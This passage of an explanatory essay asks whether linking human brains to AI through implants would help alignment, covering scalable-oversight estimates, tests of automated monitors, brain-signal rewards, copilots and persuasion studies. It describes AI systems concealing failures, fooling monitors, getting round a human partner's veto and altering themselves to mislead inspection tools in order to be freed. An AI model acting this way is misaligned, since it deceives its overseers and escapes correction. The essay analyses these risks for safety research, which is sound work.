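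The team then estimated what would happen if people built up oversight in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

As an invented example, suppose the strongest AI is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, but the game favours Guards by 400 points. The two are then evenly matched, so a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points each, each step has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With four equal steps, the overall chance falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. If the game didn't favour Guards, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

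Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were only 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

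Such odds would be unacceptable for an aircraft. The exact percentages are a poor guide to today's systems, though, because the games were simple, the models were early by today's standards, and they tried to deceive only because the researchers told them to. It is more useful to know that oversight works better when the gap is small and the task favours the overseer.

An implant could help if it made the first overseer better. If it raised a person's rating by 100 points, their chance of winning an even contest would rise from 50% to 64%, but their chance against an AI 1,000 points ahead would rise only from 0.3% to 0.6%. Training, better tools or an easier way of checking could add the same 100 points without surgery.

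AI checkers also have weaknesses that extra computing won't remove. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that they face the same risks as the systems they watch, and that finding a problem doesn't by itself prevent it. The difficulty is greatest for work that is easy to do but hard to verify. AI systems can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning or conceal failures, which makes them hard for anyone to monitor. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can become overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong, so the people in charge may not realise it has stopped working.

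One way to test an automatic checker is to plant known faults and count how many it catches. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's automatic check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, with some of the attacks kept secret from Anthropic throughout. Testers need only compare what they planted with what the checker found, so they can learn a lot about the checker without reading most of its work. But they can plant only faults that they, or an AI they trust, can think of, and a more capable AI might make faults that neither thought of.

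## Which way influence would flow between a person and a connected AI

Merger helps with alignment only if the person shapes the AI more than the AI shapes the person, which is the argument's fifth premise. So far, machines have learned little from recordings of brain activity that they could not have learned from button presses. In the other direction, AI can already change people's minds through text, and a link that writes to the brain would give it a more direct route.

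### Teaching an AI from brain activity

Developers already train AI on human judgement, usually by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. These ratings leave a lot out, such as whether someone marked an answer down because they found it false, rude or just dull.

Long thought brain recordings could provide more and better data. Developers could train a model to imitate people's brain activity along with their words, hoping it would learn to think more like them. Or they could use brain activity as a more detailed approval signal, which might register amusement, disgust and doubt at the same time. But Long also noted that someone has to work out what each pattern of activity means, and that the result may be no better than asking people for a score from 1 to 10. Signals that are easier to collect, such as facial expression and heart rate, were also largely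 unexplored.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Donoso, who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would train AI using recordings of brain activity. Voluntary actions start in the brain, so brain activity in principle contains all the information in a person's observable actions. The proposal depends on scanners also recording something useful that never shows up in those actions, such as how a person weighed two options before choosing one. The paper is purely theoretical. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists related research routes, including working out the objectives of the brain's own learning.

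In January 2023, 16 researchers spent two hours ranking ideas for using neurotechnology to help align AI. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* sorts the ideas into six groups, one of which would use brain signals as a reward for AI. An ambitious version would measure the well-being of much of humanity through cheap devices. The participants thought the ideas that would help alignment most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. These were quick guesses by a small group, though its members were inclined to take the subject seriously.

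### What the experiments found

The simplest useful signal is the error-related potential, an involuntary electrical response to seeing a mistake that can be detected with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used it to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Software estimated the probability *p* that an observer had perceived an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 − *p* in addition to its reward for finishing the task. Late in training, this arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% for an arm that learned only from successes and collisions and 54% for one with a carefully engineered reward.

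The researchers replayed recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes, so nobody watched this arm. The simulation itself presumably had to determine when to replay an "error" recording. If so, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a noisy signal, but not that it got any new information from human brains.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a similar system did best when the brain signal had a moderate influence on the reward.

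| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 14% |

The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so their exact order means little. But they give no reason to think that more brain data is always better.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ten healthy young adults looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder predicted their answers correctly 81% of the time from the two seconds of brain activity that ended just before each press. With equal numbers of each answer, the decoder provides about 0.3 bits per image, compared with one bit from the button.

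The team then used the decoder to trigger new attempts. When it detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the instructions and produced another image. The share of images that satisfied people rose from 65% to 92% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 28% for an older model, Stable Diffusion XL. These comparisons are with the first image, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the brain signal. If each GPT-4o image independently had a 65% chance of pleasing someone, a person with a "try again" button would get a satisfactory image within two attempts 88% of the time and within three 96% of the time. The decoder makes more sense for the users the team has in mind, who can't press a button.

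In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried to teach language models moral judgement directly by training them on brain scans of people judging moral and immoral acts. The models' moral answers were not consistently more accurate than with ordinary training, and their internal activity did not become significantly more like the brain's. The models were tiny by current standards and scan data of this kind is scarce, so a larger attempt might still work.

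### Whether the brain holds values a machine could read

Brain activity must contain more information than people's words and actions do, but these experiments were not designed to find it. Zhang's team trained a decoder on button presses and scored it on how well it predicted them, so at best a decoder like that reproduces the presses. To show that brain recordings add something, researchers would have to use them to predict a better judgement, such as what the person will think of an answer after a week's reflection, more accurately than the person's initial rating does.

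Even a perfect brain recording might not reveal what someone values. niplav cites the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021), who doubt that the brain keeps its values in any one place. People's reactions can also differ from their values. A smoker who is trying to quit still craves cigarettes, and detecting both the craving and the resolution to quit would not determine which of them an AI should serve.

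A more basic limit is what the person knows. An error signal appears only if the person notices an error. If an AI hides a flaw in 10,000 lines of code and the reviewer misses it, the reviewer's brain will show no error signal, and better data about the reviewer's judgement won't improve that judgement.

Brain data might help most when someone half-notices a problem and clicks "approve" anyway, as tired reviewers do. A decoder could flag the command for a second look, but decoders are not yet accurate enough for this. If ten commands in 1,000 were dangerous and the rest harmless, a decoder that classified 81% of each kind correctly would flag about eight dangerous commands and 188 harmless ones, and the reviewer would soon learn to ignore the flags.

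Another risk is that a connected AI may defer to a person less as it learns more about them. Some proposals for safe AI have the system defer to people because it is uncertain what they want. Once it is confident that it can predict them, it loses that reason to defer, even if its predictions are wrong.

### Who is in control when software helps

EEG signals are weak, so engineers often use software to infer what the user probably means. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one such system, by Lee and colleagues. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the copilot let healthy people hit 2.1 times as many targets with a cursor in a given time, and a paralysed participant 3.9 times as many. The paralysed participant also moved blocks with a robotic arm, succeeding 93% of the time with the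 copilot and never without it. *Data: Brain-computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) says that an interface has to perform well enough to outweigh its costs and risks, and that copilots may make this possible.

The help also moves some of the decision into the software. Suppose the brain signal favours the left-hand block by three to one, but the copilot has learned that this user picks the right-hand block nine times out of ten. Combining the two gives odds of three to one for the right, so the arm goes right. Usually that is what the user wants. But when the user wants the left-hand block, the arm still goes right unless the brain signal favours the left by more than nine to one.

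Success rates in a laboratory task don't show which way influence flows, because everyone agrees on what counts as success. The review lists unknown targets and changing conditions as problems for future work. A copilot with its own goals would only have to bias its guesses when the signal was unclear, and the user would see an arm that nearly always obeyed. People will probably also want to hand over more control. The editorial *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* describes a system in which users can either steer a robot directly or just name a goal. Giving the robot more autonomy reduced users' workload without making the task less accurate.

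The same issue arises with speech. The 183,060 sentences that Card and colleagues counted are clearly T15's own, even though a language model helped produce them. He decided what to say, and the model only helped predict which words he had tried to pronounce.

It would be different if the software proposed the content. Suppose a user begins "I'd rather not" and the system offers "have visitors today". Accepting takes one signal, while composing something else takes several seconds. After thousands of sentences, the user might sound more and more like the typical speaker the language model predicts, despite having confirmed every word. Confirming a sentence therefore gives a person less control than composing it, especially when saying something else would be difficult.

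### Why adaptation cuts both ways

Learning to use a signal means learning to rely on it. Dadarlat's monkeys combined sight and brain stimulation by giving more weight to whichever was more reliable. Suppose a person's own estimates have a typical error of three units and an AI's signal has a typical error of one. By the same formula, the signal should get 90% of the weight, and the combined estimate is better than either alone. But the person learns to give the signal that much weight because it has been accurate for years, so if the AI then lies and sends a value that is wrong by ten units, the person's estimate moves by nine.

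Brains can recover from a misleading signal. The infrared rats soon adjusted to swapped sensors, presumably because following the signal no longer led them to water. Someone who relies on an AI for things they can't check would get no such correction.

Stimulation can also change behaviour without conveying any information. Deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses through electrodes far below the cortex, relieves the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* counts it among the invasive interfaces that raise ethical concerns. In a case Dutch doctors published in 2004, stimulation made a man with Parkinson's manic, and he ran up serious debts. Adjusting the stimulator restored his judgement but left him bedridden. Other patients have said they no longer feel like themselves. The disease and its drugs can also affect mood and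 self-control, so individual cases can't show how often stimulation is the cause. But the Dutch patient's behaviour changed when the settings did, even though nobody had given him a reason to behave differently.

That device had no goals, but niplav worries about an AI that does. People have had much practice resisting manipulation through speech, but the brain did not evolve to resist an opponent that acts on its neurons. Engineers could restrict the AI to a few bits and a small area of the brain, but this would reduce both the danger and the usefulness. *Elon Musk claims Neuralink’s brain implants will ‘save’ memories like photos* (Kahn, Vanian and Khan, 2022) makes a similar objection to Musk's promise that people with implants could "go along for the ride", saying that a two-way implant could just as easily let superintelligent machines control people.

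### What persuasion by text suggests

Nobody has tested an AI that tries to manipulate someone through an implant. The nearest evidence comes from chatbot experiments on persuasion, which differs from manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them to bypass that process.

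*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Elite debaters chose the policy issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. Compared with a neutral chat, they shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

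The AI's advantage came from how much it said and how quickly, which is worrying for merger because Musk proposes to make the flow from AI to person faster still. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the experiments, the number of claims closely predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were also very poor at telling when their partner had made things up. The faster flow therefore gave the AI more influence, with no sign that it helped people judge what they were hearing.

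Other findings are more reassuring. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks it moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuades people in the real world as it does in studies.

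The covert chatbot could influence users only when the topic came up, and most people presumably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often. They can also close the chat window. A permanent link to the brain would remove both obstacles, so the small effect is weaker evidence about implants than about chatbots.

Warnings help people resist persuasion, at least in text. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested, while a plain label did little. But people can discount an AI's ideas only if they know which ideas came from it. If an AI's conclusions felt like their own thoughts, as Musk hopes, it would be hard to know which thoughts to distrust.

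### The argument that merging presupposes alignment

An unaligned AI would have a reason to work around its human partner, because removing the partner would help it achieve almost any goal. This is why niplav calls removal a "convergent instrumental strategy". Merging would then be safe only if the AI were already aligned or did not pursue its goals so single-mindedly.

The danger begins when the AI does better by getting round its partner than by cooperating. In an invented example, the partner would veto 20% of the AI's plans, so if the AI cooperates, a plan goes ahead 80% of the time. If it tries to get round the partner, it succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise people shut it down. It therefore gains by trying only when *s* is above 80%. A weak AI with a 10% chance does better by cooperating, whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is little evidence about how it will behave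 later. As it becomes more capable, *s* rises. A link that writes to the brain raises *s* further, because a partner whose mind the AI has changed won't use the veto.

This weakens the case for forming the link while AI is still weak. Years of partnership might usefully shape the AI's goals as it grew, but that would be alignment through training, and nobody has shown that training works better through electrodes than through a keyboard. niplav also rejects the comparison with the cortex and the limbic system, because the limbic system is not a smarter agent with different goals.

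The claim that merging presupposes alignment is too strong as a general rule, because alignment comes in degrees. An AI that shares most of its partner's aims has less to gain from conflict and more to gain from being understood, so a better link might correct small misunderstandings before they grow. The claim also applies to any form of supervision, since an AI with other goals has a reason to get around a person at a keyboard too. Merger would also give that AI access to the supervisor's brain. The claim is therefore still hard to reject for the case that worried Musk in 2017, a very capable AI with different goals.

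### Links that only read

The simplest reply is to let the AI read from the brain but never write to it. niplav accepts that this would prevent a takeover through stimulation. But a merger is supposed to work in both directions, and this would give up the AI's input to the brain.

The AI could still influence the person through a screen, and reading the person's brain activity would help it do so. Zhang's system kept revising an image until the viewer's brain activity suggested satisfaction. Applied to a message, the same process would search for wording that satisfied the reader, whether or not it was true. An AI could also influence people through the tools researchers use to look inside it. In niplav's example, an AI that understood those tools could alter itself so that they detected signs of suffering, to persuade someone to set it free.

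A read-only link would be safer if the recordings went to a separate team for later training and the AI in use never saw them. That is a sensible design for an alignment aid, but few people would call it merging.

### Asking the user to confirm

Another safeguard is to require the person to approve anything important. This works well for T15 because he knows better than anyone what he meant to say, but a supervisor has no such special knowledge of what an AI's plan will do. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

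Confirmation is also a weak safeguard if the AI has already changed what the person wants, because they will sincerely approve. A better rule would require people to confirm major decisions with the link off, after a delay and with advice from someone who doesn't use the same AI. Persuasion faded over several months, which suggests that a delay could help. But the people persuaded had only brief contact with the AI, and someone who reconnected every morning would renew its influence. Long delays would also sacrifice the speed that merger is meant to provide.

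### An AI that starts out as part of the person

The most ambitious reply is that the AI need not be a separate agent. *From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (Serruya, 2026) proposes something close to this for a surgeon who lost much of the function of the left side of his brain to a stroke. Current interfaces depend on intact areas of cortex that plan movement and speech. The proposed system, the Auxilium, would sit outside the skull, connect to the remaining cortex and supply the functions the stroke destroyed. It exists only as a design, but it gives a concrete example of how an AI could be part of a person.

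A connected AI that could not function without a human partner would have less reason to get rid of that person, but it might still steer them. Something can be part of a person and still work against their interests, as an addiction does. The AI's designers would have to choose what it learned from and what it learned to pursue, which is the alignment problem on a smaller scale. If it learned only from one person's brain and life, it might be fairly safe, but it would probably be much less capable than AI trained on the whole internet. People would still need some way to control the more capable systems.

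It would also be hard to tell whether the person had been helped or replaced. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) concludes that enhancement implants raise basic questions about who people are and ought to be. One check would be to switch the system off for a few weeks and ask whether the person still endorses the decisions they made with it. A healthy adult could do this in the early years, before their brain came to depend on the system. But the system might be supplying the abilities Serruya's patient would need to judge it, so the check would not be possible for him.
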